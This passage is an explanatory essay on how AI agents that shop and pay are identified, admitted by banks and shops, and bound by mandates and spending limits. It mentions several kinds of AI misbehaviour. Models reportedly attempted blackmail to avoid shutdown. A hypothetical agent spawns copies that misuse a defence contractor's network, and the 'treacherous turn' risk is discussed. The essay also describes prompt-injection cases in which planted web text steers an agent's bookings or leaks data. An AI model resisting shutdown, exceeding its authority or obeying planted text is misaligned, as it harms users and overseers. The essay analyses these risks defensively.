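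The remaining way to detect the swap is the behavioural fingerprint, which might give a useful warning that something has changed but is weak proof of identity. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, rejects behavioural fingerprints entirely because an agent can respond differently to the same prompt. This objection goes a little too far, since the average over thousands of purchases may stay steady even when single answers vary. But the average would also shift after a legitimate update, and it would barely move if the malicious model misbehaved only on one hotel's website.

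*AgentDID* (2026) also uses decentralised identifiers, but has qualified issuers verify the claims in an agent's record. Its sample credential lists a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of planning and tool use, including 0.75 for online shopping. The issuer's signature makes it hard to inflate the score later. But the score applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, and the hotel can't learn from it who sent the agent.

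*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main problem is establishing who is legally responsible for an agent, which existing technical protocols can't do. They can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system. The paper's proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each AI system as a "legal object" tied to at least one identified legal person. Each registered system would also have contracts in software form, and its actions would be evaluated against them as it worked.

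An independent registry, with a role for government, would keep these records. If someone made a false entry, a court would at least have a named person or company to start from, provided the name was genuine. That is a serious condition, because researchers posing as shady clients easily found sellers of anonymous companies. Blycha and colleagues list registry governance and empirical testing among their open questions.

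A registry also does nothing about agents that never register. Blycha and colleagues therefore want organisations to admit only registered agents, which would give honest providers a strong reason to sign up. But until most agents were registered, a shop with that policy would turn away many good customers. How a website recognises an agent on arrival is a separate problem.

### What one identifier should name

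All these designs need a definition of what counts as one agent. Defining one company is rarely difficult, because it is legally created on a particular day and entered in a register. For Mira's agent, an identifier could refer to at least five things: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training); the deployment (the weights together with the provider's instructions, tools and settings); one running copy; one session, such as a single conversation or task; or Mira's account with the provider.

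Agents can copy themselves, change models and share memories, and each candidate handles these differently.

| What the identifier names | The agent copies itself | The provider updates the model | Copies share a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All copies have the same identifier, as do other customers' agents | The identifier changes, even if Mira notices nothing | The memory is outside the weights, so the identifier doesn't reflect it |
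| Deployment | All copies and all customers have the same identifier | The identifier can stay if the record lists each version | One identifier covers many customers' separate memories |
| Running copy | Each copy needs its own identifier | The new copy needs a new identifier | Copies that act on the same information look unrelated |
| Session | One identifier may cover several copies | It matters only if the task outlasts the update | Text planted in one session can take effect in another |
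| Account | All copies lead back to Mira | The identifier stays the same | The identifier fits, if the memory belongs to the account |

Suppose Mira's agent starts three copies of itself to compare hotels, all sharing one memory. On Monday, one copy reads a web page with planted text and saves a note that Mira always wants the Hotel Aurora. On Tuesday, the provider updates the model. On Wednesday, another copy reads the note and books the Aurora.

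An identifier for the running copy would lead an investigator to Wednesday's copy, whose only mistake was to trust its own notes. A session identifier would have the same problem. An identifier for the weights would point to the new model, although the old one was tricked. The account identifies whose agent it was, which is what the hotel most needs to know, but it doesn't show what went wrong. To find that out, the provider needs to know which version was running on Monday and what it read.

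No single identifier is enough. The account is the best one to rely on for a consumer's agent, because it stays the same when the agent is copied or updated and can be traced to a person. The provider could also attach the deployment version and session to each action to help later investigations. But an account may not show who was using the agent, since several employees may share it or a thief may take it over.

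GLEIF's working paper proposes a similar arrangement for companies. It would keep the core identifier stable, record changes to the agent alongside it and note when each configuration had permission to act. GLEIF acknowledges that there is no settled way to prove that the software running at the moment of payment is the configuration the company authorised. Some practitioners GLEIF consulted would avoid this problem by not identifying agents and instead checking at each step that someone with authority had permitted the action. That works well for deciding whether to accept a payment, but a provider that wants to find every agent with the same fault still needs to know which version each one was running.

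Identifying agents more finely also costs more, because every credential in the chain has to be checked. The extra cost hardly matters for a €410 hotel room, but payments on x402, a payment system for agents, averaged about 39 cents on the Base blockchain in May 2026. GLEIF's paper estimates that if a million agents each made 10,000 tiny payments a day, checking a chain of four credentials every time could cost as much as the payments themselves. Giving every short-lived copy of an agent its own credential would add to the cost.

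### A legal entity that holds the keys

Tying agents to accounts works as long as the person behind the account can control the agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect this to be the case less and less often. The paper opens with a story set in 2030, in which somebody lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which bring in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the swarm has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

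Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that might matter legally. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a human, as KYC does for a payment, and they think proposals like Chan's could provide it. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals.

Proponents of thick identity want it for deterrence. An agent that works for months with little supervision will make many decisions that no human sees, so the threat of suing the human may not prevent much. If the law could instead take away something the agent needs for its goals, a competent agent would have a reason to behave. But the penalty must fall on the right agent, and neither a running copy nor a set of weights reliably corresponds to one set of goals.

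One proposal is to create a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, and let AI systems sort themselves into these corporations. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits like an ordinary company, and identifiable humans would have to own it. But AI systems would run it, which company law does not currently allow. Delaware, for instance, requires directors to be human.

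Legally, an A-corp acts only through a digital certificate. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass narrower permissions to other AI systems. A contract binds the A-corp if and only if it carries the certificate. A hotel dealing with an A-corp would only have to check the certificate, however many models had worked on the booking.

The A-corp provides thin identity immediately, through its owners, while thick identity is supposed to develop over time. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. Its manager therefore has reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, since others might spend the money on their own projects. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their resources and fail. Those that survive should behave much like a single actor, however many AI copies they contain. Arbel and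 colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they want the law to require them.

One objection is that this treats software too much like a person. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument is practical and doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious. That is fair, but the argument does depend on AI systems having fairly stable goals and taking care to avoid losses. They cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those experiments suggest that a model will sometimes act to protect itself, but they don't show that it would make safer deals because its A-corp might have to pay damages.

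Desai and Riedl's warning about legal personhood also applies to A-corps, because an owner could use one to escape blame. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But they say the hard cases are those where no human was watching. In those cases, the victim might have a claim only against the A-corp and could recover no more than it has. The law could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, as it does for some businesses today. It would also need reliable records of who the owners are.

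A thief who obtained an A-corp's certificate could sign contracts that looked exactly like the A-corp's own, and someone would have to decide whether the A-corp or the other party should bear the loss. An A-corp would have every reason to guard its certificate, as Arbel and colleagues rightly say, but ordinary companies have the same reason to guard their passwords and still have them stolen.

Arbel and colleagues also discuss the risk of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave, and the risk that people gradually lose power to AI systems. Both are harder to answer than the objection to treating software as a person, because the A-corp works by letting AI systems control money and computing power. A system planning to turn on its owners would, like a safe one, guard its resources and obey the law in the meantime, so good behaviour by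 an A-corp would be poor evidence that it was safe.

The A-corp would be an excessive legal structure for an agent that books Mira's trip and then stops, since her account already leads to someone who can pay. The case for it is stronger for agents that run a business for months and start other agents.

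## How banks and shops recognise an agent and decide whether to admit it

A bank can look up Mira's agent in a register only if it knows which agent is connecting. In 2026 it often doesn't know that an agent is connecting at all, because personal agents usually log in with the customer's own password. An agent can also read account data through an intermediary such as Plaid, or identify itself and receive its own permissions. How much the bank or shop learns depends on the route, which helps explain why several large American banks turned agents away that autumn.

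### Logging in as the customer

When Mira's agent logs in with her password, the bank may still find clues that she didn't type it herself. Muse, for example, runs its own browser on a virtual machine (a simulated computer in the cloud), according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. A bank can check whether a login comes from a data centre or whether the clicks are suspiciously regular. But some people reach their bank through an employer's network that runs through a data centre, so a strict filter would lock them out too.

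Even if the bank correctly guesses that software is using the account, it can't tell whether Mira or a thief sent the software. It can't see her instructions either. She may have asked it only for her balance, but she can't limit what the password allows (PyTorchKR, *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, 2026, a summary on a Korean developers' forum).

Muse pays with a new card number for each purchase. This limits the damage if a shop leaks the number, but it also stops the shop from using the card to recognise a returning customer.

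### Reading data through an intermediary

If Mira connects her account through Plaid, a large bank will typically send her to its own login page, where she agrees to share certain data. The bank then gives Plaid an access token, and Plaid passes the data to Muse, which doesn't receive her password. Hong reports that the data can include details of her mortgage.

Here the bank knows that Mira agreed, because she logged in herself, and it knows that Plaid is collecting the data. It can't see what Muse does with the data. Text planted on a web page might still trick the agent into revealing her balance to a stranger, but nobody can move her money with a read-only token, so the worst outcome is a loss of privacy. The same limit means her agent can tell her a bill is due but can't pay it.

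### Signed web requests

An agent that identifies itself needs some way to prove that it is telling the truth, since anyone can write "Muse" in a web request. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules, uses digital signatures for this:

1. The provider creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
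2. When the agent requests a page from a shop, it signs the request. The signature covers the shop's web address and an expiry time, and the request includes a pointer to the provider's public key.
3. The shop, or a company that filters the shop's traffic, fetches the key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the shop knows which provider's key signed the request, and it decides whether to let that provider's agents in.

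A thief who copies the signature can't use it at another shop or after it expires. But the shop knows only which company runs the agent, not whether Mira sent it.

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet company Cloudflare in October 2025, and it uses the same kind of signature. Visa vets the agents and vouches for their keys, so a small hotel doesn't have to assess every provider itself. The agent also signals whether it is browsing or buying, and it can pass on details that help the shop recognise the customer.

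poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), which an independent tracker of agent standards compiled, places both systems in an "identity" layer. Whether a customer has allowed the agent to use her account, and how far, belongs to a separate "consent" layer. The tracker admits that the borders are fuzzy and that a business may end up checking both.

Neither system can detect a hijacked agent. If planted text causes Mira's agent to book the wrong hotel, the agent will still sign the request correctly.

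### The Personal Agent Protocol

The most widely backed attempt at the consent layer is the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, which Meta and the customer-service AI company Sierra announced on 6 October 2026. Two other companies, Decagon and Instinct, launched a competing standard the same day, but their standard has since become an input to Poppy's working group. Sierra announced version 1.0 of Poppy on 13 November.

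Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes a protocol that lets companies give agents partial access instead of blocking them or giving them everything. In its hotel example, any agent may search for rooms, an agent whose user has signed in may see reservations, and an agent may book a room only with the user's approval. If the hotel in Lisbon adopted the protocol, Mira's agent would go through four stages.

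**Discovery.** The hotel publishes a file called poppy.json at a fixed address on its website. The file gives the hotel's name, the ways an agent can connect and the permissions an agent can request. The agent then looks up the hotel's sign-in service and checks that the service lists the hotel's web address, so a scam site can't pass off the hotel's sign-in service as its own.

**Guest access.** The agent starts without signing in, which is enough to ask about prices or cancellation rules. It still has to prove which agent it is. Charles (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, describes how this works in software that his company, Datalayer, wrote for the October draft. The agent sends a statement signed with its key, and the company replies with a short-lived access token that is bound to the same key. The agent must supply a fresh proof that it holds the key with every request, so a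 thief who steals only the token can't use it. (One common type of connection, the Model Context Protocol, uses an ordinary token that works on a single server.)

If the task involves Mira's account, she signs in on the hotel's own page. A hotel may also let the agent sign in for her with her email and password. In Charles's software, the password goes to the company without reaching the language model, so planted text can't trick the model into giving it away. But when the agent signs in, the hotel has weaker evidence that Mira was present, and the protocol lets it offer fewer permissions.

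**Choice of access.** In October the only choice was between read-only and write access, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026). Under version 1.0 a company can define narrower permissions. PyTorchKR reproduces a sample file in which a shop lists separate permissions for seeing orders, returning or exchanging items, and changing saved addresses. The file also marks which changes are irreversible. Mira could therefore let her agent see a reservation but not cancel it. The access lasts until she or the hotel withdraws it.

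After these stages the hotel knows far more than it would from a password login.

| What the bank or shop wants to know | Password login | Read-only data through an intermediary | Agent that identifies itself and signs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this software? | It has to guess | Yes | Yes |
| Who runs it? | Unknown | The intermediary, and often the app it serves | The provider |
| Did the customer agree? | Unknown, since a thief could have the password | Yes, on the bank's own page | Yes, if she signed in herself |
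| What did she allow? | Unknown | Reading certain data | The permissions she chose |
| What remains hidden? | Almost everything about the agent | What the agent does with the data | Whether this particular action is what she wanted |

The last gap is serious for anyone who handles money. A permission to make bookings doesn't include Mira's €500 limit, which belongs in a mandate. Signed approvals and payments tied to them were still on the protocol's roadmap in November.

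An add-on to the October draft, which Charles's software also supports, is a partial solution. The company proposes a specific action, the customer approves that exact version, and the company carries it out at most once. If the hotel raised the price from €410 to €450 after Mira approved, it would need to ask her again. Without a signature from Mira, though, the hotel would have trouble proving later that she, not her agent, had approved the €410.

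### How far version 1.0 had spread

According to Sierra, every shop on the e-commerce platform Shopify publishes a Poppy file automatically, and Muse looks for one on every site it visits. More than 100 companies had joined as design partners by the November release. OpenAI and Visa were among them, but Amazon, Google and Anthropic were not on poppy.md's lists as of 11 October.

These numbers make adoption look further along than it was. On 17 November PyTorchKR examined the files of three Shopify shops and of Mercury, which provides banking services. All four used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supported only 1.0 couldn't have used any of them. Four files are a tiny sample, but one belonged to one of the three companies that Sierra had presented as live examples.

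Of the other two, Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and flight status, and open a booking using its reference number and the passenger's surname. Its loyalty scheme members can have an agent look for an upgrade, which they approve before paying. The lender Synchrony was only exploring how agents might help people find products they could afford.

Mercury lets agents request transfers as well as check balances and sort receipts. It sends the money only after the request has passed the account's own approval policy, so the bank doesn't have to trust the agent's judgement. For example, a business that requires two people to approve large payments can keep that rule when an agent makes the request.

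### The refusals of autumn 2026

America's largest banks were moving the other way. On 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent", since this was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson told Hong that the bank turns away outside agents it detects trying to log in with customers' banking credentials, but supports data sharing through open banking providers, a group that includes Plaid. JPMorgan therefore mainly refuses agents that use customers' passwords, and still allows read-only access through these providers.

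Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios article that relies mostly on unnamed sources, that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and that Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Banks were also rewriting their terms of service. But most had allowed agents read-only access, which they already give to budgeting apps such as Quicken, or were moving towards it.

According to the same report, many banks can't tell whether the user is directing an agent's activity. One executive said their bank struggles to tell agents apart, or to tell an agent the customer authorised from one that has "gone rogue" and got into the customer's account. This fits what a bank can see from a password login, and it is the report's most believable claim.

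More alarmingly, the report claims that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, including by contacting call centres. But a bank that can't see those instructions can't easily tell whether an agent is following them, and an agent that phones a call centre may be doing exactly what its user wanted. Similarly, most of the "unauthorized" access that Mills describes lacked only the bank's permission, since the customers had handed over their logins.

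A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That denial does not rule out that customers' own agents had logged in, or that the bank had decided to block them.

### Amazon against Perplexity and Muse

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon alleged that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and argued that software that shops for customers should operate openly and respect a store's decision not to take part. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as that user.

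The district court gave Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it in August 2026. The appeals court's reasoning helps Perplexity against a claim under computer-hacking law, but it doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone. Amazon could still win later in the case, because a decision about a preliminary injunction is partly a prediction of who will win.

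The ruling secured little for shoppers, as Amazon's block of Muse in September shows. A shop that can't get a court to keep an agent out can still use technical barriers and its conditions of use.

The two disputes also give providers an incentive to disguise their agents. If a shop blocks every agent it recognises, agents that identify themselves are shut out, while disguised ones may get through. The Personal Agent Protocol's founders complain that companies put more and more work into detecting agents while agents try to avoid detection. A signature can help a shop admit the agents it wants, but it doesn't help the shop detect agents that don't sign.

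### Security, competition and choice

Banks have good reasons to refuse password logins by agents. A hijacked agent could empty an account in minutes, and transferred money is often hard to recover. AI agents have also already carried out attacks. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them.

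That campaign is weaker evidence for blocking customers' agents than it first appears, because criminals ran the agents involved and won't ask for permission under any protocol. If anything, a bank would find attackers more easily if legitimate agents identified themselves, because it could treat the remaining automated logins with more suspicion.

The case for admitting agents starts from the customer's choice. If Mira may use a browser, a screen reader or a human assistant, she can reasonably ask why a bank or shop should veto her software. Businesses also have commercial reasons to refuse. *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026), an opinion piece by a consultant, predicts that brands, loyalty and upselling will matter less once agents can compare offers in seconds. Amazon, for example, earns a great deal from advertisements, which work less well when no human sees them, and it has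 its own shopping assistants.

But forcing businesses to admit agents could strengthen other large companies. Neely points out that whoever handles sessions across many shops will learn patterns of demand that no single shop can see, and that most customers will accept whatever permissions the software recommends. Meta, which helped to write the protocol and runs Muse, is well placed to gain both advantages. If shops admit only agents that Visa or another gatekeeper has approved, a small provider could also be shut out, however safe its software is.

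How a company treats an agent that identifies itself and accepts limits helps show whether it refuses agents for security or out of self-interest. Security is a good reason to refuse shared passwords, but a much weaker reason to refuse an agent that can only read data, or one whose payments the customer must approve on the bank's own page. In August the German bank Scalable Capital let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but customers had to approve each trade and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

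JPMorgan's position was defensible by this standard in October, since it allowed data sharing and Dimon said the bank was building its own tools. It would be harder to defend if the bank kept refusing agents that had solved the password problem. Amazon's total block of Muse is harder to explain by security alone, because a shop can reverse a mistaken order more easily than a bank can recover a transfer, although an Amazon account does hold saved cards and addresses.

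### When a bank must accept a representative

Disputes over whether banks should accept an agent's authority long predate AI agents. A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another to act for them, often an adult child who will manage an ageing parent's money. Banks sometimes refused valid documents because they might have to pay if the signature was forged or the principal had cancelled the document. Families then had to go to court to get the money they needed for the parent's care.

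Section 119 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law for US states, protects those who accept a power of attorney. If the document has been acknowledged before a notary, a bank that accepts it in good faith may presume that the signature is genuine. The bank may also treat the power as valid and still in force unless it actually knows otherwise. It doesn't have to investigate, but it can ask the human agent to certify facts under penalty of perjury, or ask for a lawyer's opinion.

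Section 120 penalises those who refuse without a good reason. In the broader of two versions states can choose from, a bank has seven business days to accept the power or request one of those assurances. Once it receives the assurance, it has five business days to accept the power. It can't insist on its own form. A court can order a bank that breaks these rules to accept the power and pay the other side's legal costs.

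The exceptions are broad. A bank may refuse if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or that the human agent lacks authority for the transaction. It may also refuse if dealing with the agent would conflict with federal law, or if it wouldn't have to carry out the same transaction for the principal herself.

Mira's software can't use this law, because the Act defines an agent as a person. The order of its two steps is still instructive, because section 119 protects good-faith reliance before section 120 imposes a duty to admit. Most arguments for opening banks to AI agents are for a duty like the one in section 120. But banks currently have nothing like section 119 for software, so a bank that admits an agent and then loses money can't point to a rule that protects it for relying on the agent in good faith. Refusal is therefore the cautious choice, even for a bank that doesn't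 want to suppress competition.

A consent page could support such a rule better than a notarised document does. The notary checks Mira's identity once, perhaps years before anybody uses the power, but the bank can authenticate her itself on the day and record which permissions she chose. But section 119 also works because a human agent who lies in a certificate risks prosecution. A program can't be prosecuted, so the provider would have to give the assurance and accept liability if it was false.

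The deadlines would also need to change, because an agent trying to buy a flight can't wait the seven business days that are reasonable for a daughter with a paper document. A bank could instead decide once whether to recognise a provider, then check each request automatically.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive already requires banks to let a licensed provider read an account or start a payment when the customer has consented. A bank may refuse only for objective reasons, backed by evidence, that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access. The provider must identify itself to the bank and answer to a regulator, which is more than most suppliers of personal agents do today.

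Requiring shops to accept agents is harder to justify, because a private shop can usually choose its customers. Even the American Act would not make Amazon deal with Mira's human representative if Amazon was free to turn away Mira herself. A duty on shops would therefore need its own legal basis, probably in competition law, where it would matter how much of the market the shop controls and whether it favours its own agent.

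## Mandates and spending limits

After a bank or hotel admits Mira's agent, it still has to decide whether she allowed this particular payment. Courts have long dealt with written limits on human agents and can fill in whatever a document leaves open. A program that checks payments can't do that, so a mandate for software has to specify far more.

### Powers of attorney, bank mandates and signing limits

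A general power of attorney lets a human agent manage most of the principal's affairs, while a limited one covers a particular job, such as selling a house. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an American model law, requires even an agent with a general power to have express permission to give away the principal's property, change who benefits from a life insurance policy, or pass the authority on to someone else (section 201).

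Courts have traditionally read powers of attorney narrowly. In *Bryant, Powis and Bryant v La Banque du Peuple* (1893), the Privy Council in London looked for authority "within the four corners of the instrument", either in express words or by necessary implication. In *Jacobs v Morris* (1902), a merchant had authorised a human agent to buy goods for his business, and the agent borrowed money in the merchant's name from lenders who had not read the power of attorney. The English Court of Appeal decided that a power to buy did not include a power to borrow, so the loan did not bind the merchant.

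In a bank mandate, a customer tells the bank who may operate an account and how, for instance that any two directors may sign together. A bank that pays without the right signatures usually bears the loss. In *Liggett v Barclays Bank* (1928), Barclays had paid cheques with one director's signature instead of two. The judge still gave the bank credit for cheques that had paid genuine suppliers, since the company would otherwise have had its debts paid at the bank's expense.

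Companies also set signing limits, such as a rule that managers may sign contracts worth up to €10,000 and only directors may sign larger ones. Outsiders rarely see these rules. In *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), a company's directors borrowed from a bank without the shareholders' resolution that the company's rules required. The court held the company to the debt because the bank could assume that the company had followed its internal procedures.

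A human agent who exceeds a limit can still bind the principal through apparent authority, as Edison's company found. The principal can then try to recover the loss from the agent. If the agent lacked apparent authority, the principal can reject the deal or ratify it (approve it afterwards). If the principal rejects it, the counterparty can usually sue the agent for implying that he had authority.

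Nobody can sue Mira's software, so her limits need to take effect before a payment goes through. The old cases also suggest that she should show her limits to the counterparty. A hotel that had received her signed €500 limit could hardly argue that it thought she had allowed €600.

### Three linked credentials

South and colleagues propose a way to attach such limits to an agent. It builds on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Mira logs in to an identity service and registers her agent there. The agent then carries three credentials:

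- **The user credential** identifies Mira. The identity service signs it, as it does for an ordinary login.
- **The agent credential** identifies the software and can list what it is able to do and where it tends to fail.
- **The delegation credential** states what the agent may do for Mira and when that permission expires. It can also give an address where a counterparty can check whether she has withdrawn it. Mira signs this one herself.

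The delegation credential contains hashes of the other two. If a thief copies it and presents it with a different agent, the hashes don't match and the hotel can refuse.

South and colleagues give a good example of how the agent credential's list of weaknesses can be used. A doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary password. The agent reads only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment and produces a diagnosis from the rest. If the agent had logged in with a credential stating that it couldn't process video, the portal could have requested a human review.

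Somebody still has to turn Mira's wishes into rules that a computer can check. South and colleagues separate limits on resources, such as files, accounts and websites, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Resources are easy to list, and ordinary software can block access to them even if the language model has been tricked. Tasks are much harder to define. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate a plain instruction into formal rules, which the user then reviews and corrects.

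In one of the paper's examples, a user lets an agent read and change the folders about a project but not the financial ones, and the model lists which folders the rule covers. If it fails to recognize a folder called "Q3 forecast" as financial, the resulting rule will be precise but wrong. The paper leaves the reliability of translating instructions into rules to future work, so for now the user's review is the main safeguard.

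### A purchase through Google's protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Version 0.2, released alongside the donation, added support for purchases that an agent makes while its user is away.

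AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and the companies that handle the payment check it. Either kind can be closed, approving one specific purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet.

Mira approves mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a screen in her wallet app. It has to run on ordinary code, with no language model involved. If she is present for the whole purchase, it goes as follows, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

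1. Her agent puts together a booking with the hotel, and the hotel signs the details.
2. The agent chooses a card from her wallet and drafts closed checkout and payment mandates for this booking.
3. The trusted surface shows her both mandates. She approves with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, a stand-in for her card number.
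5. The agent gives the hotel the token and the checkout mandate. The hotel compares the mandate with the current booking and starts the payment.
6. The hotel's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this booking. It signs a payment receipt, and the hotel signs a checkout receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the booking that the hotel signed, so a thief can't use the payment mandate for a different booking.

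If Mira wants the agent to book without her, she has to approve open mandates in advance. The agent first repeats back what it thinks she wants, then drafts the mandates with her limits. The trusted surface signs them once she approves. The mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief can't use them without the matching secret key.

Hours later, the agent finds a room and the hotel signs the details. The agent signs the closed mandates itself and presents them together with the open ones. The wallet checks the payment against Mira's limits, and the hotel checks that she allowed this room.

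| What needs a signature | Mira present | Mira absent |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates with her limits | Not used | Trusted surface, after she approves |
| Booking details | Hotel, before she approves | Hotel, after she has left |
| Closed mandates for this booking | Trusted surface, after she approves | The agent, with its own key |
| Receipts | Hotel and payment processor | Hotel and payment processor |

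If the hotel can't tell whether a booking meets one of Mira's limits, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the booking herself.

How much the trusted surface's signature proves depends on whose key it uses. In one version of AP2, it uses a credential that Mira holds, perhaps issued by her bank. In the other, it uses the provider's key, which the provider must prevent the agent from accessing. In that case, the hotel has proof only that the provider vouches for Mira's approval. That may be enough for the hotel to accept a booking, but it would be weaker evidence if Mira and the provider later disagreed about what she had approved.

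AP2 also works only where businesses support it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard AP2 is designed to work with, the mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. Card systems don't routinely carry details of what a consumer authorised. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a way for shops, banks and card networks to see these details, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports.

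### The test a payment must pass

Whoever checks a payment under Mira's Lisbon mandate should accept it only if all of these are true:

1. The action is in scope, meaning that it books travel to Lisbon or a room there.
2. The amount is no more than €500.
3. Past spending plus the new amount is no more than €800.
4. The 48 hours have not run out.
5. Mira has not revoked the mandate.

Suppose the agent has already paid €430 for a flight. The same test gives different answers for several requests it might make next:

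| Next request | Total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel for €410 | €840 | Refuse: over the total |
| Hotel for €370 | €800 | Accept |
| Concert ticket for €90 | €520 | Refuse: out of scope |
| Hotel for €370, after 50 hours | €800 | Refuse: expired |
| Hotel for €370, after Mira cancels the mandate | €800 | Refuse: revoked |

The €500 cap has no further effect at this stage, since only €370 is left.

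*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a checking program that sits between an agent and the services it uses and applies tests of this kind. The program refuses a request if the mandate is missing, expired or unreadable. No language model takes part in the decision, so planted text can't sway it toward approving a payment. The program is still under construction, and the paper gives a plan for measuring its performance but no results.

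AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines standard fields for most of the test, including an amount range for each payment, a total budget, a list of permitted payees and a range of dates. However, the verification steps for shops and wallets don't spell out a check for revocation. The protocol relies more on short lifetimes, and its sample mandate lasts one hour, while Mira's would last 48 hours.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the per-payment cap as a whole number of cents, so €500 would be 50000, but gives an example of 100.50. The total budget has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. If one company writes €800 as 800 and another reads that as cents, Mira's budget shrinks to €8. The opposite mistake would raise it to €80,000.

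Mira's trip doesn't fit the format well in any case. An open checkout mandate can't be split across several checkouts, and each open payment mandate has to refer to its checkout mandate. If an airline sells the flight and a hotel sells the room, Mira would probably need a separate pair of mandates for each, with no shared total. She could set limits of €430 for the flight and €370 for the room, or €800 in total. But if the flight cost only €300, the agent couldn't spend the other €130 on a better room.

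### Two payments at once

A shared total is more flexible, but it creates a problem when two agents pay at nearly the same time. For example, the flight and hotel agents might both send their requests at ten o'clock, before either has spent anything.

| Time | Flight for €430 | Hotel for €410 | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Checker reads €0 spent | Checker reads €0 spent | €0 |
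| 10:00:01 | 0 + 430 is under 800: accept | 0 + 410 is under 800: accept | €0 |
| 10:00:02 | Payment goes through | Payment goes through | €840 |

Each check was correct when the checker made it. An attacker who controlled an agent could exploit the gap by sending many requests at once.

AP2 adds a payment to the running total only after approval, so it needs another defence against overlapping purchases. An agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so this rule applies to the ordinary code around the model. Wallets and payment companies may also reject overlapping purchases, but AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* does not require them to. If the provider wrote the code around the model badly and the wallet doesn't check, both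 payments could go through.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) use a more robust method, in which the checker reserves the money before approving the payment. It compares the request with the money available and sets the amount aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt. If the flight request arrives first, the checker reserves €430 and leaves €370. The hotel request for €410 then fails, even though the airline hasn't been paid yet. Hotels similarly place a hold on a guest's card at check-in.

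When the flight payment succeeds, the reserved €430 becomes spending. If it fails, the money becomes available again. A payment request that gets no reply is harder to handle, because the money may or may not have moved. Blackburn and colleagues would have the system check whether the payment went through before trying again. Until it knows, the system has to keep the €430 reserved, or another request could spend the same money.

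The authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system they describe, but the case for reservation is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on their product. Reservation can, however, block a purchase unnecessarily. If the airline eventually rejects the €430 payment, the €410 hotel would have fitted the budget, but somebody else may have taken the room by then.

Spending limits also need to count payments scheduled for later. Dakota, a company whose software lets agents schedule payments, counts each one against the budget for the period when it falls due, so an agent can't commit next month's money twice before it leaves the account.

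Reservation works only if every request is counted against the same running total. Mira's wallet is a sensible place to keep that total because both agents need the wallet to pay. But if the flight agent used a card in one wallet and the hotel agent used a card in another, each wallet would count only the spending on its own card, and both would accept the requests. Racioppi lists how totals should work when agents pass authority to each other as an open question.

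### What limits can't capture

Mira wants a decent hotel near the centre, but no exact test exists for that. A program could require three stars, a guest rating of at least 8 out of 10 and a location within 1.5 kilometres of Rossio square. A hotel above a nightclub might pass this test, while a lovely guesthouse rated 7.9 would fail. A hotel could also inflate its rating with fake reviews.

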